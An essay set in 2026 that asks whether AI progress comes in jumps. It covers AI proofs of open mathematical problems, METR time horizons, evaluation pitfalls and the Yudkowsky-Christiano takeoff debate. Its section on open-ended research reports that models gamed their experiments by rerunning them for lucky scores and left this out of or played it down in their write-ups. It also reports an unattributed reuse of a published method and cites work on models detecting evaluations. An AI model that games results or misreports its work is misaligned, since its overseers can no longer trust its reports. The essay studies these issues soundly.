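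Two laboratories reached the same 47-year-old goal on the same day, which makes it less likely that the result came from a lucky run or one exceptional mathematician. Their models may have become strong enough at about the same time, or both teams may have built on the same recent work. Either way, the ability doesn't seem to be limited to one unusual model.

### What could explain the proofs

The 2026 models may reason in a way that earlier ones could not. The strongest evidence is the suggestion of √X links, which surprised a leading expert on the problem. But a surprising idea doesn't show how it was produced. If Claude made a thousand suggestions and Alpöge remembers the best few dozen, those are less remarkable than if it had made only fifty. Anthropic could settle this by counting the suggestions in its records and having number theorists grade a random sample.

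The models may instead reason much as earlier ones did, but for longer and with fewer mistakes. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) had already noted that AI agents struggled more with stringing actions together than with single steps. More reliable steps, with Lean to catch mistakes, could explain much longer proofs.

The size of the Riemann proof is misleading as evidence for this explanation. A group led by Luke Sernau soon rewrote its 17 million lines as about 76,000. Alpöge had said that a written version would exceed 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge later called this figure a joke, put the real length at 60,000 pages and guessed that most of it was unnecessary.

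Mathematics may also simply be a favourable field for AI, because a computer can easily check an answer. This makes reinforcement learning easier and lets a trained model discard its wrong answers. Epoch AI found that the faster progress since 2024 was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers can be checked this way, and warned that it might not extend to other work.

Theories in physics are harder to check than mathematical proofs. Days after the Riemann proof, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist who works at Stanford and OpenAI, published an 83-page quantum theory of gravity developed with GPT-6 Astra over about 400 million tokens. VentureBeat reports that physicists are contesting it. Lean could check the algebra in such a theory, but no program can check whether the theory describes the real world. Astra may have reasoned as well about gravity as it does about mathematics,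 but there is no easy test that would quickly show whether it did.

Easy checking explains where abilities appear early, but it's compatible with either account of how the models reason. To separate those accounts, researchers could give an older model exactly the guidance that Alpöge gave Claude, including the toy setting. If the older model proposed a similar chain but made mistakes in the details, the models would differ mostly in the length and reliability of their reasoning. If it never proposed anything like the chain in thousands of attempts, that would be better evidence for a new kind of reasoning. The older model's training would need to have ended before November 2026, so that its training data couldn't include the proof.

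### Failures at open-ended research

If these models had acquired a new and general way of thinking, it should probably help with research whose results are harder to check. The evidence so far is mostly disappointing.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which models had to invent a training method. Their results were compared with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method developed by humans in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen the SDPO paper. Each received 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips (GPUs) and a strong existing method to improve on, but no internet access. They had to come up with ideas, write the code, run experiments and decide what to try next.

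On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. Adjusting for the slowdown reduced the figure to 15%, and Sol seems to have reached that by copying older methods. Fable 5's method didn't improve on the starting point. Both models repeatedly ran nearly identical experiments until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its own reruns.

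Even when Fable 5 was given the text of the SDPO paper, it couldn't match the published result. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas is a bottleneck, as well as coming up with them. The comparison is harsh in one respect, because SDPO is a human success chosen after the fact. Most human attempts to invent a training method presumably fail too, and nobody has measured how often a good researcher with 3,000 GPU-hours would match SDPO.

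In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions from unpublished projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

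Ordinary office work is less open-ended, but it involves more context than most benchmarks do. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models regular tasks from the research group Epoch AI, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the work as they would an employee's. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In a later round with newer models, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none of the six models tested met Epoch AI's standard for employees, although two of them led the group's capability index.

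*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between models' abilities on checkable and open-ended tasks. Whether the gap is growing depends on how it is measured. Suppose that both abilities double every six months, but open-ended ability is two years behind. Models might then manage checkable tasks of 16 hours and open-ended tasks of 1 hour. A year later, they would manage 64 hours and 4 hours. The gap would have grown from 15 hours to 60, but the lag would still be two years. Models have improved on at least one open-ended task, METR's test-design task, where the best new models have gone from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year.

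These failures count against a new kind of thinking that works equally well everywhere. They are weaker evidence about the Riemann proof, because Alpöge guided an unreleased model for weeks and could check its work, whereas the models in Owen and Bye's test were older and worked alone. A fairer comparison would pair the model that helped Alpöge with a machine learning expert for the same length of time.

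### Time horizons

Benchmarks cover many tasks and can rank models, but they may not be able to show whether a new level of cognition has emerged. Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues (2026) ask in *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years* whether the recent acceleration is "a change in kind or a change in budget", and suspect that benchmark curves can't answer this. METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt at a more meaningful measure, and its recent history shows that a good test can stop working just as models become most interesting.

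To estimate the horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, METR fits a curve to the model's results, roughly of the form

chance of success = σ(β × log₂(h/t))

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon, β describes how quickly success declines on longer tasks, and σ is the usual S-shaped function. If h is 5 hours and β is 0.6, the model completes half of all 5-hour tasks, about 80% of 1-hour tasks and about 20% of 25-hour tasks. A five-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that someone can leave the model alone for five hours and expect good work.

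Between 2019 and 2025 the horizon doubled steadily. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated that it had doubled around every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in the first part of 2025. He saw no very large jumps, even though laboratories had greatly expanded reinforcement learning by then.

The exact horizons are less reliable than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for people who failed tasks and for human completion times that METR had estimated. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. However, a systematic error in the human times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is more than five months of progress at 135 days per doubling.

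Models have much shorter horizons on work inside companies than on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used capability-index scores to estimate horizons at 80% success, and compared them with those OpenAI and Google measured on their own staff's work. The benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison matched the models and the success rate but not the tasks, and real tasks often depend on unwritten knowledge about a company's code. The results suggest that a large rise in the benchmark horizon can overstate the change in what a model does at work.

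### How a ceiling hides a jump

By early 2026 METR's tasks were nearly too easy to measure the newest models. *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (AXRP, 2026) gives a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025. Opus 4.6 followed two and a half months later with a horizon of about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for that figure. If the Opus 4.5 figure is about right, the real improvement could be anything from 10% to almost fourteenfold, which is too wide a range to show whether there was a jump.

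The interval is so wide because most of the original tasks had taken people 8 hours or less, as METR (2026) explains in a progress report. Suppose one model has a true horizon of 12 hours and another of 60, with β at 0.6 for both. On 8-hour tasks, the first succeeds 59% of the time and the second 85%. If the test has ten such tasks, the first model will typically complete 6 and the second 8 or 9, a difference that luck alone could easily produce.

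The obvious remedy is to build longer tasks, and METR added some, along with more open-ended ones, in its update for the last quarter of 2026. This is laborious, because people have to spend days or weeks on each task to establish how long it takes. Kinniment and colleagues acknowledge in the update's title that capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

Another remedy is to measure how much a model speeds people up. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of their own working time to make a training program run faster, with help from either Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. Results on a test like this can keep improving until the program can't run any faster. But this was a pilot with one task, and a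 speed-up measures how useful a model is without showing whether it thinks differently.

### Leaks, weak prompts and hidden models

If the answer to a test leaks into training data, higher scores can look like a transition that never happened. While Owen and Bye were preparing their results, newer models came out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of all by partly rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging where the idea came from. Someone who saw only the scores might have concluded that models had suddenly become inventive between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6. The researchers avoided this mistake because they read the record of Astra's work and saw that the model had searched the starting code for the term "SDPO". The lasting remedy is to test each new model on a discovery made after its training data was collected, which means finding a fresh discovery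 every few months.

Poor elicitation has the opposite effect and makes an ability look absent. For example, changing two settings tripled GPT-5.6's score on ARC-AGI-3. The mathematical results show the same problem on a larger scale. Most of the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt, whereas Alpöge worked with Claude for months, according to Torres's summary of Quanta's report. If an outside evaluator had asked the same model once for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, it would very probably have failed, and the evaluator might have recorded that it couldn't do this kind of research. Evaluators can reduce this risk by giving experts enough time to work with a model and by publishing how much help it received along with its score.

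Models may also notice that someone is testing them. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed models a thousand transcripts from tests and ordinary use. The best models told the two apart much better than chance, though not as well as people did. This doesn't prove that models perform differently when they recognise a test, but one that did could hide an ability or put in unusual effort. A developer would then see a threshold that depended on how the test looked. The best safeguard is to take tasks from ordinary work, as Epoch AI did, and compare the results with those from recognisable tests of the same skill.

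The strongest models may not be available to test. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, notes that the proof came from an unreleased model. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026 but withheld it because it could find and exploit security flaws. The public first used a restricted version, Fable 5, in June. Dating the change by public releases would therefore have placed it at least two months late.

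Outside evaluators can get around this if a company gives them access. METR had extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but the report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

### Users' reports of thresholds

People who use these models every day often report sudden changes that don't appear in the averages. Willison (2026), in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, identifies three:

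- In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 models made coding agents reliable enough for daily use.
- In June and July 2026, Fable 5 could solve most problems by persistent trial and error, provided it had a clear goal and the right tools.
- In September and October 2026, several models became good at 3D modelling, and Claude Opus 5.5 could make a game that was fun to play.

Willison is an experienced programmer who constantly tests new models, so these reports deserve attention. The change he explains best came in November 2025. Before Opus 4.5, he had to correct the coding agent so often that it didn't clearly save time, but with Opus 4.5 the result was usually right.

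A small improvement in reliability can cause exactly this experience. Suppose a job takes a programmer 30 minutes by hand. Giving it to a model takes 10 minutes of explaining and checking, plus another 40 minutes of repairs whenever the model gets it wrong. The average time is then 10 + 40 × (1 − p) minutes, where p is the chance that the model gets it right:

| Chance that the model is right | Average time with the model | Compared with 30 minutes by hand |
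|---|---|---|
| 30% | 38 minutes | slower |
| 45% | 32 minutes | slightly slower |
| 55% | 28 minutes | slightly faster |
| 90% | 14 minutes | twice as fast |

A sensible programmer goes from never using the model at 45% to using it for every job of this kind at 55%, though nothing special happens to the model in between. The programmer then gives it harder jobs, learns how to instruct it and discovers abilities that it may have had for months. Willison notes that many programmers spent the December holidays experimenting with the new tools, so the users were changing as well as the models.

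Reliability also affects whether people think a model understands its task. When half its answers are wrong, the right ones look like luck or imitation. A slight improvement to the same mechanism can bring it to nine right answers out of ten, and users then start to treat the wrong one as a slip by something that understands the job.

The change in game design is harder to explain this way. In September Willison told an audience that it still seemed only people could make a game fun. He later told Opus 5.5 to make a strategy game it had written "a LOT more fun". The model spent 12 hours testing and rebalancing the game, and Willison found the result deeply entertaining. No program can check whether a game is fun, so this is some evidence that progress isn't limited to checkable work. But the model and the prompt had both changed since his earlier attempts, and he judged the game himself,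 knowing which model had made it.

Willison can't decide whether Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, is a fourth inflection point or an ordinary improvement. Users could test such impressions by working for a few weeks with two successive models, assigned at random with their names hidden. Each day, they would record which tasks they gave the model and how often they had to fix its work. If the new model's success rate was only slightly higher but people gave it far more work, the threshold would mainly be a change in how people used the model.

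## Attempts to forecast jumps in ability

Users such as Willison notice a threshold only after a model has crossed it, when habit and hindsight can make it look sharper than it was. A forecast would be better evidence. Forecasters have tried to predict a larger model's loss, its scores on existing tests, and the arrival of abilities that no earlier model had. They have predicted loss very well when one laboratory controls the training, but their predictions of scores have been uneven and their predictions of new abilities mostly poor.

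### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) has examples of all of these. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss on the company's own code by fitting a scaling law with a floor to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from that run, and the final loss matched it closely.

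To forecast GPT-4's test scores, OpenAI used HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It fitted the same kind of formula that Krajewski and colleagues later used for other benchmarks, but with the pass rate (the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed) in place of the share of correct answers. OpenAI registered its predictions before GPT-4's training ended. They were accurate for most groups of problems, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

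This method works only if small models already solve a problem occasionally. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and fitted the formula only to problems that every model in the comparison had solved at least once in a large number of attempts. It had no data to extrapolate from for the problems that small models never solved, and a new ability would appear on those problems.

The failure involved a task called Hindsight Neglect, from a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. If someone takes a bet with a 90% chance of winning $100 and a 10% chance of losing $10, and loses, the bet was still a good one, but larger models were more likely to judge it by its result. GPT-4 reversed this trend. Jason Wei and others had recently reported a similar reversal, so researchers knew it could happen, but extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would have predicted a further decline.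 OpenAI concluded that certain capabilities "remain hard to predict."

### Which ability appears at which loss

Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which points on OpenAI's loss chart. The GPT-4 predictions are a partial exception. OpenAI had predicted both the loss on its own code and the HumanEval pass rate from compute, so anyone could combine the two curves to find the pass rate expected at a given loss. The exception is only partial because much smaller models could already write some working code. Schaeffer and colleagues found that multiple-choice scores are harder to predict in this way.

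Yudkowsky's remark therefore seems too strong for familiar abilities but fair for new ones. Pachocki didn't name any new abilities in his forecast for a loss of 0.68 to 0.70.

People can sometimes predict when AI will reach a given standard. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports that people who extend lines on graphs had long predicted that AI would beat the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in July 2026 AI agents were statistically level with skilled human forecasters on a benchmark called ForecastBench. De Neufville, himself a forecaster, had written a year earlier that language models might be the wrong tool for forecasting because they seemed poor at producing new insights. Extending the trend gave a better prediction than his argument about what the models lacked, but this worked because AI could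 already forecast, only less well, and people had been measuring its performance.

### The dispute over abrupt progress

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued at length over whether AI would become powerful gradually or abruptly. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expected continuous progress. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Yudkowsky had a version of this argument in 2008 with the economist Robin Hanson, who thought the AI revolution would be gradual, like the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions.

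Christiano argued that before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that is already very useful. Companies will be investing heavily by then and will have found the easy improvements, so no single step is likely to be enormous. As his main test, he predicted that world output would double over some four-year period (growth of about 19% a year) before it first doubled within a single year.

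Yudkowsky replied that an earlier system can have 95% of the technology without even 10% of the effect. Chimpanzees, for example, have most of humans' brain machinery but haven't got a tenth of the way to the Moon. He also used the example of a nuclear chain reaction. After 10,000 generations, a reaction in which each neutron leads on average to 0.999 new ones has shrunk to about 0.005% of its starting size, while one with an average of 1.001 has grown about 22,000-fold.

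Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about what human evolution shows about AI. Christiano thought that evolution produced a leap because it wasn't selecting for general usefulness. AI developers are selecting for it, so he expected them to find general abilities earlier and in weaker forms. Yudkowsky answered that evolution reached humans through a fairly small change to an ape's brain, so small changes with very wide effects must exist, and AI developers could come across one too.

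Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble turning their disagreement into bets. Christiano guessed that income from Codex, OpenAI's new coding tool, might quickly reach some level below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two. Christiano objected that anyone who wants credit when events surprise others has to say in advance what they expect. This is a good objection to most predictions of jumps.

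Christiano and Yudkowsky did settle on one test, which Christiano (2022) records in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The test was whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano gave this a probability of 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. If it happened, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(16/8) = 1 bit of credit. If it didn't, Christiano would gain only log₂(92/84), or about an eighth of a bit, because both had thought success unlikely.

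Systems from OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Each scored 35 out of 42, solving every problem except the sixth, as Willison noted in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (2025). Problem 6 is usually the hardest, and Christiano had given an AI only a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem.

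Christiano had written that a gold medal would raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very abrupt rise to powerful AI, from 30% to perhaps 50%. He also argued that the bet had little bearing on whether progress is continuous, because there was almost no trend to extrapolate and few people had been working on theorem proving. Even someone who expects smooth progress in crowded fields could expect a surprise there.

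Progress since 2021 has looked more like the gradual improvement Christiano expected, but his numbers were far too low. Coding assistants became more useful over many versions, and METR's time horizons rose without any very large jump, at least until they became too long to measure well. But his forecast for coding revenue, which doubles every year from $10 million in 2021, reaches only $320 million in 2026. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue in September 2026 at around $65 billion. If even 1% of that came from coding, it was about twice the $320 million Christiano forecast.

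Progress in mathematics seems to fit Yudkowsky's view better. Christiano had expected AI to move slowly through the human range on many tasks, but it went from Olympiad gold to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in only 16 months. Neither had said how many months would count as slow.

Their larger disagreement remains open. World output has not doubled within a four-year or a one-year period. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* describes Yudkowsky's side as expecting a phase transition around human-level general intelligence, so smooth progress before that point doesn't refute their view.

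### Steinhardt's argument that more is different

In 2022 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, argued in an essay that future systems would differ qualitatively from current ones. He drew on the physicist Philip Anderson's phrase "more is different". Uranium starts a chain reaction only when enough of it is packed together, traffic jams when there are too many cars on the road, and DNA can store a genome while small molecules can't. His examples from machine learning included few-shot learning and grokking.

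Steinhardt's argument is a good reason to expect some surprises, but it can't show that a particular system is close to a surprise. Few-shot learning and grokking have also turned out to be less abrupt than they first seemed.

Uranium also shows that people can predict a sharp threshold if they understand what causes it. When Enrico Fermi's team built the first reactor in Chicago in 1942, they measured the neutrons as they added each layer and could predict roughly when the reaction would sustain itself. Nobody knows what the equivalent measurement would be for general reasoning. Nanda and colleagues found such a measurement for modular addition, but only by studying a network that had already learned it.

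### Jumps in the history of technology

Without a theory that predicts jumps in ability, forecasters can look at how often other technologies have jumped. The research group AI Impacts measured each jump by the years of progress it equalled at the earlier rate. For example, if the top speed of ships had been rising by 1 km/h every five years and a new design added 4 km/h at once, that jump would equal 20 years of progress. According to the magazine Discover, the group counts a jump of more than 10 years as moderate and one of more than 100 years as large, and early nuclear weapons were a jump of about 6,000 years.

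*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that a review of 37 trends found ten events that clearly added more than a century of progress at once. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) lists another 53 events with smaller or less certain jumps.

These numbers overstate how common large jumps are, because the group went looking for them. It started with around ninety suggestions of changes that might have been abrupt, many of them from replies to questions on Facebook and Quora (AI Impacts, 2019). *A prior for technological discontinuities* starts with 50 technologies instead. Its author found big jumps in 12 and guessed that a third of these would count as large and clear after closer study. That would be 4 in 50, or 8%, which the author suspected was still too high.

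AI Impacts considers the default chance of any particular large jump quite low. It found the arguments that artificial general intelligence would be an exception "uncompelling, but not decisively so".

One reason to be careful about applying this rate to cognition is that the method needs an earlier trend. If models solve no important open problems for years and then solve hundreds, the earlier rate is zero, and no number of years at that rate would equal the jump.

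The measure is also very demanding in a field that moves quickly. METR's time horizon has historically doubled every 210 days, and at that pace ten years of progress would multiply it about 170,000-fold. To count as even a moderate jump, a single model would have to advance from one-minute tasks to tasks longer than a working year. A tenfold rise overnight would transform how people use AI, but it would equal less than two years of progress at that pace.

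A base rate for ships or explosives also covers only one measure of one product. A change in how a model learns could affect hundreds of abilities at once, as the change from apes to humans did. A jump of that kind would matter far more than a jump in the speed of ships, though that isn't a reason to expect one.

### How recent forecasts turned out

Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and the general public underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* mentions an earlier study in which experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress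 on three benchmarks.

A survey of 421 people at around the start of 2025 went much better. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines that could do every job by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives their results, which make up the first four rows here:

| Forecaster | Question | Median or personal forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
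| Survey | SWE-bench Verified (programming), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Survey | Cybench (computer security), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| Survey | combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Todd, August 2025 | FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd, August 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro (programming), end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by end of 2025 |

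FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems with known answers. Todd was more optimistic than most of his panel, yet his forecast for the end of 2026 was lower than the survey's earlier forecast for the end of 2025. The two groups may have had different versions of the question in mind, but such a large miss by one group doesn't show that the result was unpredictable.

Some public predictions have instead overestimated AI progress. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent ones by September 2026, and only the Olympiad gold had come true. The four failures were predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code, outsmart any human and join the workforce, all by dates that have passed. The site picks the most prominent claims, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about forecasters in general.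 The results do suggest that people have expected AI to affect jobs sooner than it has, while underestimating how quickly its test scores would improve.

### Missed jumps or a faster trend

If forecasters missed because steady trends ran faster than they expected, their misses aren't evidence of a new level of cognition. Todd gives two reasons for his own errors that fit this explanation. In early 2025 he didn't know whether progress would stay on the faster path that began in 2024, so he often chose a number halfway between the fast path and the slow one. He also hadn't appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% can be as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

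The best forecast of the FrontierMath score depends heavily on where the trend starts. Before OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, the best score was 2%. By the end of 2025 it was 40.7%. If the log-odds of a right answer had kept rising at the same pace for nine more months, the score would have reached about 90%, close to the actual 94%. But a trend that starts from the 24% o3 had already scored leads only to about 55%. The result in 2026 could therefore have been a continuation of a fast trend, or a second acceleration after the jump that came with o3.

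The evidence from time horizons is clearer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that asked how long a software task a model would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The best figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. Experts expected 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5, close to what a doubling every 210 days would give. Doubling every 135 days, the faster pace of early 2025, would give about 5.5 hours. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model.

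The panel also seems to have expected the trend to slow sharply. The median expert gave even odds that models would manage 8-hour tasks by 2030, although they would reach that length in September 2027 if it doubled every 210 days. Experts gave a median date of 2050, and superforecasters 2047, for AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it comes this century.

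Forecasters also seem to be swayed by the prevailing mood. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* shows that people brought their predicted dates for general AI forward in 2023 and 2024, pushed them back in 2025 and brought them forward again in 2026. Epoch AI's capability index rose at its faster pace throughout 2025, so the later dates people gave that year didn't reflect a slowdown in the measured trend.

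Open mathematical problems are the best candidate for a jump that forecasters missed. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem. Todd put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. He counts OpenAI's September 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes equations as the first such solution, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, was one of the few people who had predicted anything like this, in a July 2025 forecast that Marcus called "pure fantasy".

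Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights, so he misjudged how the two abilities are related as well as how fast one was improving. Zinner (2026), in *The Order We Assumed*, describes a similar mistake in his newsletter's February forecast, which treated some milestones as prerequisites for others. Solving open problems may need a separate kind of thinking, which models then acquired remarkably fast, or it may need the same kind of thinking with fewer errors, in which case the forecasters were wrong to treat it as separate. Nobody had regularly measured how close models came to solving open problems, so no earlier trend can settle which explanation is right.

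### What a testable forecast would state

A clearly defined ability can still be hard to forecast. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, try to predict when an "Automated Coder" will arrive. This is an AI that a leading company would give up its human software engineers to keep, if it had to choose between them for coding work. They had been using METR's time horizons, but they don't know which horizon corresponds to such a system, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers. They track the speed-up minus one, so two doublings would take engineers from 1.5 times their normal speed to 2 times and then 3 times. This measure is closer to the ability they want to predict, but the forecast still assumes that the trend will continue until that ability arrives.

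The standard also has to stay fixed. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years ago even his sceptical colleagues would have agreed to panic when AI solved Millennium problems. He complains that people now dismiss each such result and name a harder one. People who believe a jump is coming can also shift the standard, by counting whatever a new model happens to do well as evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute defines general AI precisely, but the forecast counts as fulfilled when more than half of the panel agree that such a system exists, so the panel's standards could still shift somewhat.

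A forecast of a new level would therefore need something like the following, with invented numbers:

| Part of the forecast | Example |
|---|---|
| Ability | solving research problems in mathematics without human guidance |
| Test | 100 open problems that mathematicians choose after the model's training data ends, with a fixed computing budget |
| Threshold | at least 40 solved |
| Loss | the first OpenAI base model below 0.70, with the same post-training as models at 0.80, 0.76 and 0.73 |
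| Forecast from the existing trend | no more than 15 solved |
| Result that would refute it | fewer than 40 solved, or a steady rise across all four models |

People leave out the forecast from the trend more often than any other part. Without it, a model that solved 40 problems would seem to confirm a jump even if earlier models had solved 10, 20 and 30. Someone predicting a new mechanism would also have to say in advance what researchers should find inside the model and what should happen when they alter it.

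Forecasts can be scored if they are stated as probabilities. If a believer in the jump gives it a 30% chance and someone relying on the trend gives it 3%, the believer gains log₂(30/3), or 3.3 bits, if it happens and loses about half a bit if it doesn't. Yudkowsky gained only one bit from the Olympiad bet because the two probabilities were so close. A few forecasts on which people disagree more strongly would provide much more evidence, as long as people record the failures too.

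A laboratory could make such a forecast before it starts training. In 2023 OpenAI said it planned to register predictions for a range of abilities before large training runs, and hoped this would become a common goal in the field. OpenAI could register such a forecast for the next model it expects to bring below 0.70.
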